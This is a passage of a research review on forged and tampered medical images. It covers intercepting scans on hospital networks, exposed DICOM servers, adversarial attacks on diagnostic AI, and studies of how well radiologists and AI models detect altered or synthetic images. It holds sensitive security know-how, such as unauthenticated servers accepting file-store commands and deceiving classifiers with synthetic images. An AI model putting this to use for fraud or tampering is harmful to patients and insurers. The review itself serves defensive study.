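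In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues tested a hospital's network with the hospital's permission. They entered the radiology department at night and took 30 seconds to connect a small device between a CT scanner and the network. They scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images on their way to storage. The scanner sent the scan twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted, but the images were readable both times. Within ten minutes the device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

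The team reports that it could intercept and change scans on the working network. But the test used scans of a dummy rather than a patient, and no doctor made a diagnosis from an altered one. The team tested separately whether its forged tumours could deceive radiologists. Together the two experiments make a complete attack plausible, though nobody carried one out from start to finish. The network test covered only one hospital, but the weakness was probably not unique to it. Mirsky and colleagues learned from their inquiries that hospitals did not commonly encrypt internal imaging traffic, partly because old equipment could not support it.

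### Imaging servers on the open internet

The hospital test required somebody to enter the building, but some imaging servers accept connections from anywhere on the internet. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, searched for such servers in January 2026 and found 6,646 addresses that seemed to offer DICOM services. They discarded 2,625 as probable decoys set up by security researchers to observe attackers, or as other false results. That left 4,021 services, of which 3,979 accepted a connection without checking who was connecting. None of the 3,979 used encryption, and 1,551 ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely.

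Other counts are of a similar size. In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers with a quick search. HIPAA Journal reports a more recent count of 3,627 servers in over 100 countries, about a third of them in the United States. That count comes from the security company Trend Micro, whose report *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* explains that DICOM dates from a time when hospital networks were cut off from the internet. Another security company found more than 30 exposed systems in Britain, according to Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026). These figures don't prove that exposure is growing, because the methods differ. For example, Yaben and colleagues would have reported a total two-thirds higher if they hadn't filtered out decoys.

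It is also unclear how many of these servers matter to patients. Yaben and colleagues could link only five addresses to hospitals, along with several clinics, although they warn that their method of identifying owners is incomplete. About half of the services had disappeared by April, and the team thinks most of these were temporary or had changed address. But many such servers clearly hold more than test files. An earlier researcher who did open the records on 3,806 exposed servers found more than 16 million containing personal data.

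For ethical reasons, Yaben and colleagues did not try to read or change any records, but they installed six DICOM products on their own computers. The basic settings let anyone who could connect use every command, including the one that stores new files. This suggests that outsiders could tamper with images on many of the exposed servers, but it doesn't prove that anyone has.

The team also ran two decoy servers for 324 days to see what visitors would do. They recorded 15 requests for the complete list of fake patients, from three sources. Twelve came from an academic institution that describes its scans as harmless. The team reports no attempts to tamper with images, but this is weak evidence because the decoy software supports only a few commands, mainly for finding and copying records. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, had also identified both servers as decoys, so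 a careful attacker would probably have avoided them.

### Attacks on diagnostic AI in use

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2019 that they knew of no adversarial attack on a medical AI system in actual use. Nobody has established whether that is still true in 2026. The New Mexico board, Highmark, and Yaben and colleagues do not describe one either, but none of them was looking for one. The board compared two X-rays by eye, Highmark's examples concern records and phone calls, and Yaben and colleagues did not open any images.

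A successful perturbation would also be easy to mistake for an ordinary error, since diagnostic models get some unaltered images wrong too. If a clinic noticed that a model had classified a harmless mole as malignant, it would probably blame the model. To show that somebody had altered the image, the clinic would need the original photograph or a reason to examine the pixel values, and it would get neither from a single wrong answer.

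### How much does the silence prove?

When fraud succeeds, nobody complains, because the insurer believes it has paid for necessary treatment and the patient trusts the dentist. Investigators are therefore more likely to find clumsy fraud, such as one X-ray submitted for 40 people, than a careful forgery that the provider uses once.

Even when someone suspects tampering, the original image may be missing or held by the suspect. Joerg Haist of the dental equipment maker Dentsply Sirona told Dentistry Today that its software keeps every original X-ray in the practice's database but does not protect exported copies. The stored original would help an honest dentist if somebody else changed a copy. But when the dentist is the suspect, an investigator has to get the original from the person with the most reason to withhold it, as happened in New Mexico.

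A lack of public reports does little to rule out the use of false images, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose each false image has a 1% chance of being publicly reported, independently of the others. If there have been 100 such images, the chance that none has been reported is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With 300 images it falls to 5%, so a lack of reports would be surprising. But if each image has only a 0.1% chance of being reported, it takes about 3,000 images to bring the chance of no reports down to 5%. Nobody knows the true chance of a report. The images also aren't really independent, because an investigator who catches one false X-ray from a dentist will probably check that dentist's other claims. A large scheme at one practice is therefore more likely to be discovered than the same number of images spread over many practices.

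The absence of reports is stronger evidence against some attacks than others. Mirsky and colleagues imagine a criminal who alters a few of a hospital's scans and demands money to reveal which ones. The hospital would have to learn of the attack for the criminal to get paid, although it might keep the matter quiet. Someone who added tumours to many patients' scans would also risk discovery, because surgeons and pathologists would keep finding healthy tissue. The absence of reports is therefore some evidence against frequent attacks of these two kinds. It is much weaker evidence about removed tumours, because doctors who later found the cancer might assume that a colleague had missed it. It is weaker still about fraud with borderline images, because nothing that happened afterwards would necessarily look wrong.

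The known cases support the view that dishonest providers start with the simplest method that works. Copying an X-ray or photographing damage they had caused themselves was enough to back up a claim.

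## Do clinicians notice when a real image has been altered?

Clinicians rarely notice a good forgery when nobody has warned them to look for one. A warning helps them catch some altered images, but it also leads them to reject genuine ones. The dental board in New Mexico had two versions of the same X-ray to compare, whereas a clinician reading a scan often has only one.

### Diagnosing an image and judging whether it is genuine

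A radiologist diagnosing a patient from a scan assumes that the scan shows that patient's body. Checking whether someone has altered the scan is a separate task, and people approach it differently from diagnosis. In the eye-tracking study *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists took about 28 seconds on average to diagnose a real X-ray but only 8 seconds to decide whether an X-ray was real, and they looked at less of the image when making that decision.

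A radiologist can miss a faint adversarial perturbation and still give the right diagnosis. Noticing an alteration doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis, because a radiologist who realises that somebody has painted over part of a lung still doesn't know what was there before.

People who concentrate on one task also tend to miss unrelated things, even large and obvious ones. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and the last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty did not report it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five such studies in radiology, some of which used unexpected objects that mattered medically,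 such as a large breast mass.

Expertise seems to do little to help people notice unexpected objects. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies from various fields and found that 56% of experts missed the unexpected object, compared with 62% of novices, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Inattentional blindness could explain why radiologists overlook a patch of odd noise where software has removed a tumour, but not why they accept an added tumour. They are looking for tumours, so in that case they see the forgery but mistake it for disease.

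Measuring how well people spot forgeries requires both the share of altered images they catch and the share of genuine images they wrongly reject, because someone who called every image a fake would catch every forgery. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, a study of images from laboratory experiments, evaluators caught 38.5% of the altered images but also rejected 38.5% of the genuine ones, so they were no better than chance at telling the two apart.

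### Reading without a warning

The most direct test of whether unsuspecting radiologists notice tampering used CT-GAN, software from 2019 that adds or removes lung nodules. Three radiologists with two, five and seven years' experience diagnosed 80 complete chest CT scans, taking about ten minutes per scan. Nobody told them the purpose of the experiment or that some of the scans had been altered. The researchers had added one to four nodules, averaging 14.4 mm across, to 30 scans of healthy patients, and had removed every nodule from 30 scans of patients with cancer. The other 20 scans were genuine. The researchers also ran the scans through a diagnostic AI that had won a $1 million lung cancer diagnosis competition in 2017.

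The table shows the number of patients in whom each reader found cancer.

| Scans | Radiologist, 2 years | Radiologist, 5 years | Radiologist, 7 years | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer added (30) | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cancer removed (30) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Genuine, with cancer (10) | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Genuine, without cancer (10) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The radiologists accepted 89 of 90 added cancers and missed 81 of 90 removed ones. They made only one mistake on the genuine scans, so poor reading in general can't explain these results. The paper's summary gives a higher success rate for removals than this 90%, at 95.8%. The AI still reported cancer in four of the 30 patients whose nodules the team had removed, although the summary describes it as completely fooled.

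Afterwards the team asked the three radiologists whether anything had seemed abnormal. One mentioned some noise in an area where the team had removed a nodule, and the other two reported nothing. The radiologists agreed that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy and that all needed follow-up, so the forgeries would have led to invasive treatment of healthy people.

A perturbation affects a human reader very differently from a model. Foote and colleagues chose 20 small squares of breast tissue that contained tumour cells, all of which their model had classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. One pathologist then labelled each square twice in its original form and twice in its perturbed form. The pathologist found tumour in 17 and then 18 of the originals, and in 18 of the perturbed squares both times. The perturbation therefore made no more difference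 than the pathologist's own inconsistency.

This is reassuring about the pathologist's diagnosis, at least for tumour tissue, since the test included no healthy squares. Foote and colleagues didn't ask about tampering, so it is unknown whether the pathologist would have detected it. If the perturbation is as faint as they intended, the pathologist couldn't have seen it.

### What a warning changes

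The CT-GAN team then told the same three radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 new scans, five of each kind. The radiologists had to identify real, fake and removed nodules. The paper gives different results in two places. In one, the attack still succeeded for 60% of the added cancers and 87% of the removed ones, and in the other for 70% and 90%.

On either set of figures, the warning helped considerably against added cancers, which the radiologists had accepted 99% of the time without it. It made almost no difference to removals, 90% of which they had missed in the first trial. This is probably because an added nodule gives a suspicious reader something to examine, whereas a removed one leaves what looks like ordinary lung, which fills much of the scan. In 30 judgements about places where the team had removed a nodule, the radiologists recognised only two removals. In 23 judgements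 about untouched tissue, they wrongly reported five.

The radiologists also had little confidence in their answers. The CT-GAN paper reasonably concludes that a radiologist who is this likely to be wrong may choose not to report a suspicion.

One of the three radiologists, who had noticed the odd noise in the first trial, identified several of the added nodules by a recurring pattern. The team later asked this radiologist to sort another 20 scans. Software had pasted a real nodule from another patient's scan into ten of them. The radiologist recognised all ten but also rejected three of the ten genuine scans. The team contrasts this result with CT-GAN's almost perfect success against readers who had no warning. The informed trial, in which radiologists rejected 30% or 40% of CT-GAN's nodules, is a fairer comparison. In-painting still deceived radiologists much more often than pasting did,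 but the difference is smaller than the team implies.

Becker and colleagues gave a vaguer warning, telling three radiologists that "the computer" had modified some of the mammograms, but not how or why. The radiologists looked at 30 altered and 30 original images, only 256 pixels across. They rated how likely each image was to show cancer and said whether they thought it had been modified. Two did no better than guessing at spotting the alterations, with AUCs of 0.48 and 0.50. The third did slightly better, at 0.66.

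The third radiologist was also the only one whose diagnoses seemed to get worse. Measured against the patients' true condition, this reader's AUC for cancer fell from 0.85 on the original images to 0.63 on the altered ones, while the other two readers' scores barely changed (0.75 and 0.77 for one, 0.67 and 0.69 for the other). Those two may have been harder to mislead because they were already getting less information from such small pictures. With so few images, though, the third radiologist's drop could also be due to chance.

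In a second round with larger images, all three radiologists became worse at detecting cancer, with AUCs falling from 0.77–0.84 on the originals to 0.59–0.69 on the altered images. But they now spotted the alterations very reliably, with AUCs of 0.92–0.97. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the faint grid that their software left, which was more visible in larger images. That is plausible, but the radiologists had also learned the results of the first round and roughly which faults to expect, so the experiment can't separate the effect of larger images from that of knowing much better what to look for.

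In the second round, the radiologists recognised nearly all the altered mammograms but still could not work out what the originals had shown. The alterations had weakened the evidence without fully reversing it. If every forgery had been perfect, a radiologist with an AUC of 0.8 on the originals would have scored about 0.2 on the altered versions, because each breast with cancer would have looked healthy and each healthy breast cancerous. In a clinic, spotting a forgery would be useful mainly because the radiologist could order a new scan.

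Radiologists often misjudge whether a lesion is real, even when they know exactly where to look. In *FreeTumor*, Wu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) showed 13 radiologists 90 CT scans, each with one tumour or COVID-19 lesion, and pointed out its position. Half of the lesions were artificial. The radiologists recognised 51.1% of the artificial lesions and were right 60.8% of the time overall, so they also mistook about 30% of the real lesions for artificial ones. Artificial tumours in the pancreas were the hardest to recognise, at 30.8%.

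*Towards Generalizable Tumor Synthesis* (2024) describes a larger test of the same type, with four radiologists and 240 CT scans for each of three organs. All four accepted more than 90% of the real tumours, but two also accepted more than 60% of the artificial ones. The developers of these tools wanted realistic tumours for training software, so they had an interest in showing that radiologists could not tell the difference. On the other hand, a forger would not tell the radiologist which tumour to inspect, or that half were fake.

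### What training does

Zhou and colleagues tested whether radiologists can learn to recognise altered mammograms. They first tested the alterations on a diagnostic AI, which reversed its answer on 251 (69.1%) of the 363 mammograms it had originally classified correctly. Removing signs of cancer changed the AI's answer on 42 of 44 images, and adding them changed it on 209 of 319.

Five breast imaging specialists then judged 436 mammograms, about half of them altered. They answered "real", "not real" or "unsure" for each image and did not have to make a diagnosis. In a training session, they then studied 100 examples, each showing an original, its altered version and a picture of the difference between them side by side. Nobody explained the examples or answered questions. Afterwards they judged 440 new mammograms.

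| Reader's experience | Altered images caught, before training | After training | Genuine images not accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 6% | 15% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 35% | 51% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 0% | 3% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 6% | 5% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 39% | 35% |

The last two columns include the images that readers marked "unsure", which never made up more than 6% of the total.

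On average, training raised the share of altered images caught from 46% to 49% and the share of genuine images not accepted from 17% to 22%. Zhou and colleagues write that the four more experienced readers got better at recognising fakes with little or no downside, but their figures support this for only one of the four. That reader, a radiologist with 12 years' experience, caught many more altered images and rejected hardly any more genuine ones.

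After training, the radiologist with 13 years' experience also caught more altered images, but mainly by becoming more suspicious of all images. This reader accepted only about 12 of the 39 genuine mammograms that showed cancer. The least experienced reader ended up doing worse than chance, rejecting 35% of the genuine images but only 27% of the altered ones.

Zhou and colleagues think some extra false alarms are acceptable, because a false alarm only leads to further checks, while a missed forgery can lead to a wrong diagnosis. That argument is reasonable for a reader who rejects 3% of genuine mammograms, but not for one who rejects half of them.

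An earlier part of the experiment suggests that suspicion kept readers from accepting genuine images even before any training. The readers judged 100 mammograms without knowing that all of them were genuine, and three of the five accepted no more than 60%. One of these three, the radiologist with seven years' experience, then accepted 94% of the genuine images in the first mixed set, up from 60%. Seeing forgeries, even unlabelled ones, had apparently helped this reader recognise genuine images, and the formal training session brought no further improvement.

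Spending longer on each image didn't help either. In the first mixed set, the radiologist with seven years' experience was the most accurate and took about 7 seconds per image, while the least experienced reader was the least accurate and took about 19.

A course with explanations and feedback might well do better than 100 unexplained examples. But the same software made both the training examples and the test images, so the observed gains may not carry over to forgeries made with another program.

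### Newer image editors

In 2018, Becker and colleagues thought the technology was not yet advanced enough to make such attacks an imminent threat. Chen and colleagues made their collection of forgeries with text-guided editors that are much newer than any tool used in the early reader studies.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested two general-purpose image models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. They gave each model a real, normal chest X-ray and asked it to add one of four conditions, using findings from a real patient's report. Four radiologists with 4 to 20 years' experience then judged whether each X-ray was real. They identified as fake 30.2% of the altered X-rays from OpenAI's model and 37.8% of those from Google's, or 34.0% overall. They also mistook 7.6% of the genuine X-rays for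 fakes. X-rays that the same models had generated from text alone were easier to identify.

A collapsed lung was the hardest condition to fake. Radiologists identified about 42% of the fakes, perhaps because the models drew the fine line at the edge of the lung poorly. The radiologists also agreed very little about which X-rays were fake.

These X-rays fall between altered and synthetic images. The models redraw the whole picture using the original as a guide, whereas CT-GAN leaves everything outside a small cube untouched. On a standard measure of similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, the results averaged 0.68 for OpenAI's model and 0.61 for Google's. Someone who still had the original could therefore find differences throughout the image, not only where the disease was.

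Specialised software preserves more of the patient's original image. In *RoentMod* (2025), a program added disease to real chest X-rays, and 745 of the 800 results were rated realistic. Such ratings are weaker evidence than a test in which readers have to tell real X-rays from fake ones. The program also added an unrequested enlarged heart to 35% to 50% of the X-rays made for each of the other conditions, so an attacker trying to fake one diagnosis might unintentionally add a second.

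The newest evidence on removals comes from *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026). Gurram used in-painting software to erase polyps, tumours and other lesions from several kinds of medical image. Two trainee doctors, each with one year's experience, looked at 128 images, half of them edited. They could not tell which images had been edited, with AUCs of 0.54 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

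Yet the trainees reported a finding in 35 of 64 readings (54.7%) of images from which Gurram had erased the lesion. Gurram suggests that the software may have left behind the lesion's effects on nearby tissue, but the trainees didn't say what they had seen. They also reported a finding in 23 of 64 readings of unedited images without a lesion, so many of the 35 findings probably come from inexperienced readers reporting too much. Colonoscopy was the only type of imaging in which the erased images looked as healthy to them as the unedited images without a lesion.

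Gurram also asked nine general-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, whether the erased lesions were present. The models answered yes for 41% to 62% of them. Even in colonoscopy, where the trainees' readings suggest that the erasing had worked, the models reported 45% of the erased polyps. Gurram explains that a question such as "Is there a polyp?" makes a model more likely to answer yes whatever the image shows, so these answers are not evidence that the models detected the forgery. An attacker who erased a polyp would often fail to change such a model's answer, but only because the answer depends too little on the image.

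### Does experience help?

Experience probably helps beginners, but studies disagree on whether it helps after that. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the six junior radiologists, who already had five to ten years of clinical experience, recognised 41.5% of the artificial lesions, compared with 51.1% for the whole group. In *Label-Free Liver Tumor Segmentation* (2023), one reader mistook 72.4% of artificial liver tumours for real ones, while a senior colleague with 15 years' experience mistook 36.8%.

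The second comparison overstates the senior reader's performance, because readers could answer "unsure" and the percentages exclude those answers. The test included 30 artificial tumours, so 36.8% can only mean 7 out of 19, and the senior reader must have been unsure about the other 11.

In the study by Wang and colleagues, the radiologist with four years' experience caught only 12% of the altered X-rays. Those with 13, 16 and 20 years caught 51%, 30% and 43%. Among the breast specialists in the study by Zhou and colleagues, the best reader had seven years' experience, and the one with 14 years caught the fewest altered images before training.

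This pattern makes sense if experience mainly teaches radiologists what disease looks like, because a convincing forgery has the features they have learned to look for. In the CT-GAN experiment, the added nodules seemed more malignant to more experienced radiologists. But each study had only 2 to 13 readers, so differences between individuals could easily hide a modest benefit of experience.

### Does higher resolution expose a forgery?

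Becker and colleagues found alterations easier to spot in larger images, but Zhou and colleagues found them slightly harder to spot. Two of Zhou's radiologists also judged smaller versions of the mammograms, at 1024 × 832 pixels instead of 1728 × 1408. Before training, one of them judged 77% of the smaller images and 61% of the larger ones correctly, and the other judged 61% and 58% correctly. The second radiologist caught fewer of the forgeries among the smaller images (31% versus 51%) but accepted far more of the genuine ones.

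The two studies can be reconciled if whether clinicians notice an alteration depends on how well the software handles a given image size. Becker's software left a stronger grid in larger images, while Zhou's larger images seem to have been more convincing. Neither study used mammograms at full clinical resolution, so neither can establish what would happen at that resolution.

The CT-GAN experiment is a better test because its radiologists had complete CT scans, which they could examine slice by slice. They still accepted nearly every added nodule as real. Full resolution does not keep radiologists from being fooled if the software alters only a small region and blends it in well.

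### What the readers did not have

None of these experiments gave readers an earlier scan of the same patient. A comparison might have revealed that a large nodule had appeared within weeks or that a tumour had vanished without treatment. The results may therefore understate how well clinicians notice alterations in scans of patients they know. The experiments are more realistic for new patients or files that arrive without any history.

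A second test by Wang and colleagues suggests how much a comparison could help. Whenever a radiologist failed to recognise an altered X-ray, the team showed it again beside a genuine X-ray of the same disease and asked which was false. The radiologists chose correctly for 79.1% of the X-rays from OpenAI's model and 84.4% of those from Google's, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The radiologist with 20 years' experience was right about 98% of the time. The traces were evidently visible to radiologists who had a real image for comparison and knew that one of the two was false. But the genuine X-ray came from a different patient, so the test doesn't show how much an earlier scan of the same patient would help.

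A dermatologist who diagnoses from photographs that patients send in cannot check the mole itself, as they could with the patient in the room. Results from radiology also may not apply to photographs of skin.

The experiments also made the readers' task easier than it would be in ordinary practice. Forgeries made up about half of the images in Zhou's main tests, and synthetic or altered X-rays made up 80% in Wang's. Wang and colleagues warn that this may have affected how vigilant the radiologists were. Altered images would presumably be very rare in a hospital, so even a low rate of false alarms would be a serious problem.

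If 10 of 10,000 chest X-rays were forged and radiologists performed as they did in Wang's study, they would catch three or four forgeries and reject about 760 genuine X-rays. That is more than 200 false alarms for every forgery caught. A hospital that investigated each alarm would spend nearly all of that effort on genuine X-rays, and its radiologists would have good reason to stop reporting suspected forgeries.

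## Can clinicians recognise an image that was generated whole?

Clinicians recognise synthetic images more often than they notice a well-made alteration, but they still miss many. In recent tests where they knew that some images were synthetic, radiologists mostly judged between 70% and 80% of them correctly. A model that generates a whole image has to get the ribs, soft tissue and noise right as well as the disease, so a suspicious reader has more places to find a mistake than in an altered scan, where nearly everything is real.

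### Seventeen radiologists and 264 X-rays

The best-known test is *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, which Mickael Tordjman and colleagues published in *Radiology* in March 2026. According to RSNA, they showed 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic, to 17 radiologists with up to 40 years' experience, from 12 centres in six countries. The study had three phases, according to its abstract, which is reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*.

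In the first phase, the radiologists did not know the study's purpose. They diagnosed 154 X-rays of various parts of the body, 77 of them generated by GPT-4o, and rated the quality of each image. When the team asked whether anything had seemed unusual, seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) said that some images were AI-generated.

This 41% is a share of the radiologists, not of the fake X-rays. A radiologist who suspected a single image counted the same as one who suspected all 77, so the first phase doesn't show what share of the fakes anyone caught. Some accounts confuse the figure with a detection rate. In May, AI or Not (2026), a company that sells detection software, announced its own results on the study's images and stated that radiologists had at first identified only 41% of the fake X-rays.

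The team then told the radiologists that some of the X-rays were synthetic and asked them to judge each one. Average accuracy was 75%, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. The third phase used 110 chest X-rays, half of them generated by the specialised model RoentGen, and average accuracy was 70%. The difference between the two averages could be due to chance. RSNA gives 62% to 78% as the range for the RoentGen images, which suggests the lowest and highest individual scores, but the abstract gives these figures as the 95% confidence interval for the average.

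Years of experience made no measurable difference. Radiologists who specialise in bones and joints did significantly better than the others, perhaps because many of the faults in GPT-4o's X-rays were in the bones.

The team gave the same task to four general-purpose AI models. On the X-rays that GPT-4o generated, GPT-4o itself was right 85% of the time and GPT-5 83%, compared with 59% for Llama 4 Maverick and 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the X-rays that RoentGen generated, the four models scored between 52% and 89%. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

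Sixteen radiologists did somewhat better on RoentGen's images in a second study. In *GazeVaLM*, Wong, Tliba and colleagues (2026) showed them 30 real and 30 synthetic chest X-rays. The radiologists classified 80.1% correctly, even though another radiologist had removed the most obviously unrealistic fakes beforehand. They had already examined the same 60 images in a diagnosis task about ten days earlier, which may have helped. The six AI models tested scored between 50% (DeepSeek 3.2) and 71.7% (GPT 5.2).

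Wong and colleagues also tracked the radiologists' eyes. Their pupils were smaller on average when they looked at synthetic X-rays, even during the diagnosis task, when nobody had told them that any were synthetic. The team calls pupil size a marker of whether an image seems authentic to the viewer. But pupils also shrink when a picture is brighter, so the synthetic X-rays may just have been brighter.

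### A false image with a clear diagnosis

A synthetic image with small faults can still serve its purpose if it leads the reader to the intended diagnosis. In the study by Tordjman and colleagues, radiologists diagnosed both real and synthetic X-rays with about 92% accuracy, according to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine. A synthetic X-ray doesn't show a real patient, so an "accurate" diagnosis presumably means the one its makers intended.

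The same happened in pathology. In *Delta Marches to autonomously learn histopathology rules by generative latent space traversals*, four pathologists looked at 80 small images of kidney cancer, half of them synthetic. They did no better than chance at telling which were real, but graded the tumours with 92% accuracy across the real and synthetic images.

Synthetic images can deceive diagnostic AI too. *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* reports that a strong skin cancer classifier labelled 83.3% of 1,000 synthetic melanomas as melanoma, compared with 98.8% of real ones. A fraudster who wanted an insurer's classifier to report melanoma could therefore expect to succeed about five times in six, without accessing the classifier or computing a perturbation.

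### Catching fakes and trusting real images

Wang and colleagues tested altered X-rays and also some that newer models from OpenAI and Google had generated from text alone. Radiologists caught 48.7% of OpenAI's and 63.5% of Google's, and accepted more than 92% of the genuine X-rays. If generated and genuine images count equally, their accuracy was about 74%, close to the 75% in the earlier study by Tordjman and colleagues. So the results don't clearly show that the newer generators' images were harder to recognise, only that these readers were less inclined to call an image fake.

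The largest test of radiologists had 182 readers but only 30 images, 20 of them synthetic. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that the readers did best on X-rays (91% correct) and worst on CT images (70%), though the study's authors did not consider the differences statistically significant. In an earlier study, *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis*, ten radiologists recognised synthetic CT images no more often than they would have by guessing.

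Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (*Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, 2024) tested whether 816 students could tell real microscope images of mouse kidney tissue from AI-generated ones. Students who had never studied tissue images were right 54.5% of the time, and those who had were right 69.3% of the time. The paper calls the second group experts, but few if any were pathologists, and Hartung and colleagues expect an experienced pathologist to do better.

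The table gives the results for studies that report both kinds of error. The last column is the average of the two before it.

| Images and readers | Synthetic images caught | Genuine images accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays generated from text, 4 radiologists | 56% | 92% | 74% |
| Several kinds of scan, 182 radiologists | 75% | 83% | 79% |
| Body CT, 10 radiologists | 52% | 67% | 59% |
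| Melanoma, first dermatologist | 91% | 51% | 71% |
| Melanoma, second dermatologist | 54% | 70% | 62% |
| Mouse kidney tissue, 526 trained students | 69% | 69% | 69% |

The first dermatologist recognised nearly all the synthetic melanomas but also judged half of the real ones to be synthetic. Both dermatologists co-authored the study, though neither had seen the synthetic images before.

In another skin study, *When expertise fails*, Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed 31 dermatologists one synthetic photograph of vitiligo, a disease that leaves white patches on the skin, and three real ones. Eight of the nine trainees recognised the fake, but only eight of the 22 experienced dermatologists did, and all three leading vitiligo specialists thought it was real. The study's accuracy figures imply that the experienced group also rejected about 60% of the genuine photographs, so they were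 more likely to judge a real photograph fake than the synthetic one. A single synthetic image isn't enough to establish that experience makes dermatologists worse at this. One of the real photographs came from a stock photo site and another from a news feature, and professional pictures may have looked artificial to them.

Readers have often been worse at spotting generated images among mammograms than among ordinary X-rays. *The Role of Synthetic Data and Generative AI in Breast Imaging* describes a test with 117 participants, 55 of them radiologists, in which only one person could reliably tell synthetic mammograms from real ones. In *MAM-E*, a radiologist with 30 years' experience had an AUC of 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

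How well clinicians recognise generated images depends heavily on the generator. In *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms*, Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2023) used several models to turn mammograms of fatty breasts into mammograms of dense ones. Three readers trying to tell these from real mammograms averaged an AUC of 0.615 on one model's images and 0.954 on another's. The second model was trained on only 98 mammograms, which came from a different make of scanner. Each generated image started from a real mammogram, so the test may have been harder than one with wholly synthetic images.

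### Clues that an image is synthetic

Tordjman has described smooth bones, straight spines and overly clean fractures, and his team's abstract also mentions uniform grain and slightly unnatural soft tissue. The readers in Garrucho and colleagues' study noticed distorted nipples, broken lines of muscle, and small dark spots that looked like holes. They also saw dense tissue piled up beside the chest muscle or missing from behind the nipple.

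Some of the best clues require medical knowledge. In the synthetic vitiligo photograph, the eyebrows and beard stayed dark over white skin, although the disease usually whitens the hair as well. The face also had a rectangular block of pigment beside the nose and a perfectly straight white band down the middle. After Shapiro and colleagues revealed which photograph was fake, all three vitiligo specialists pointed out the dark hair, but none of the trainees did. The specialists had not used this knowledge when they first judged the photograph. ChatGPT-5, which had generated the photograph, also classified it as real.

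Practice may help clinicians recognise generated images. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, cardiologists who had never heard of GANs judged synthetic heart scans no better than chance, but gave about 20% more correct answers in a second round. Tordjman and colleagues have published their images with quizzes so that clinicians can train on them.

Clues learned from one generator's images may not help clinicians recognise another's. *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* found that specialists recognised nearly every polyp image from an older GAN as generated, but mistook more than three-quarters of those from a diffusion model for real or edited photographs.

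Shrinking an image can also hide its faults. In *Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation*, radiologists did no better than guessing on chest X-rays 128 pixels wide, but were right 71% of the time at 512 pixels. Garrucho and colleagues deliberately shrank their mammograms so that readers would judge the anatomy rather than the blur and grid patterns the software had left. In *Modifying the severity and appearance of psoriasis using deep learning*, dermatologists viewed images 256 pixels wide and recognised only half of the synthetic ones. Such results probably understate how well clinicians could recognise synthetic images at full size.

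Average detection rates may overstate how well clinicians would recognise a forger's image, because a forger can make dozens of images and submit only the best. The 182 radiologists recognised 75% of the synthetic images on average, but only 24% of the radiologists recognised the most convincing one, a CT image of the head.

### When synthetic images are rare

Synthetic images, like altered ones, would presumably be rare in a hospital, so most of a reader's suspicions would be wrong.

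Suppose one image in 1,000 is synthetic, and readers are right 75% of the time about both real and synthetic images. Out of 100,000 images, 100 are synthetic, and the readers flag 75 of them. They also flag 25% of the 99,900 real images, which is 24,975. Only 75 of the 25,050 flagged images, or 0.3%, are synthetic.

The odds give the same result. These readers flag 75% of synthetic images and 25% of genuine ones, so a flag triples the odds that an image is synthetic, from 1:999 to 3:999. For half of all flags to be correct, readers who caught 75% of synthetic images would have to flag fewer than one in 1,300 genuine images.

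Readers who are more cautious about flagging images waste less effort. At the rates Wang's study found for X-rays generated from text, about 0.7% of the flagged images would be synthetic. Tordjman's readers may have been less cautious than the example assumes. He told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that they had missed one in five synthetic X-rays. If that figure comes from the test with 75% overall accuracy, they must have flagged about 30% of the genuine X-rays as synthetic. Detection software has the same problem, as *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* found for laboratory images.

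A reader who flags an image as synthetic is more likely to be right when there is already reason for suspicion. If an insurer's investigator has reason to think that one in ten of a clinic's X-rays is synthetic, the odds for any one X-ray are 1 to 9 before a reader flags it. A flag raises them to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. That may justify asking the clinic for the original file, but not accusing anyone of fraud.

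### Where a synthetic image could be used

A synthetic image is most useful for deceiving people who have nothing to compare it with. Tordjman mentions insurance claims, lawsuits and Munchausen syndrome, a disorder in which people feign illness. A claimant could send an insurer a synthetic X-ray of a broken wrist, and the insurer might not be able to tell from the image alone that it was fake. In a lawsuit, however, the other side can ask which hospital took the X-ray.

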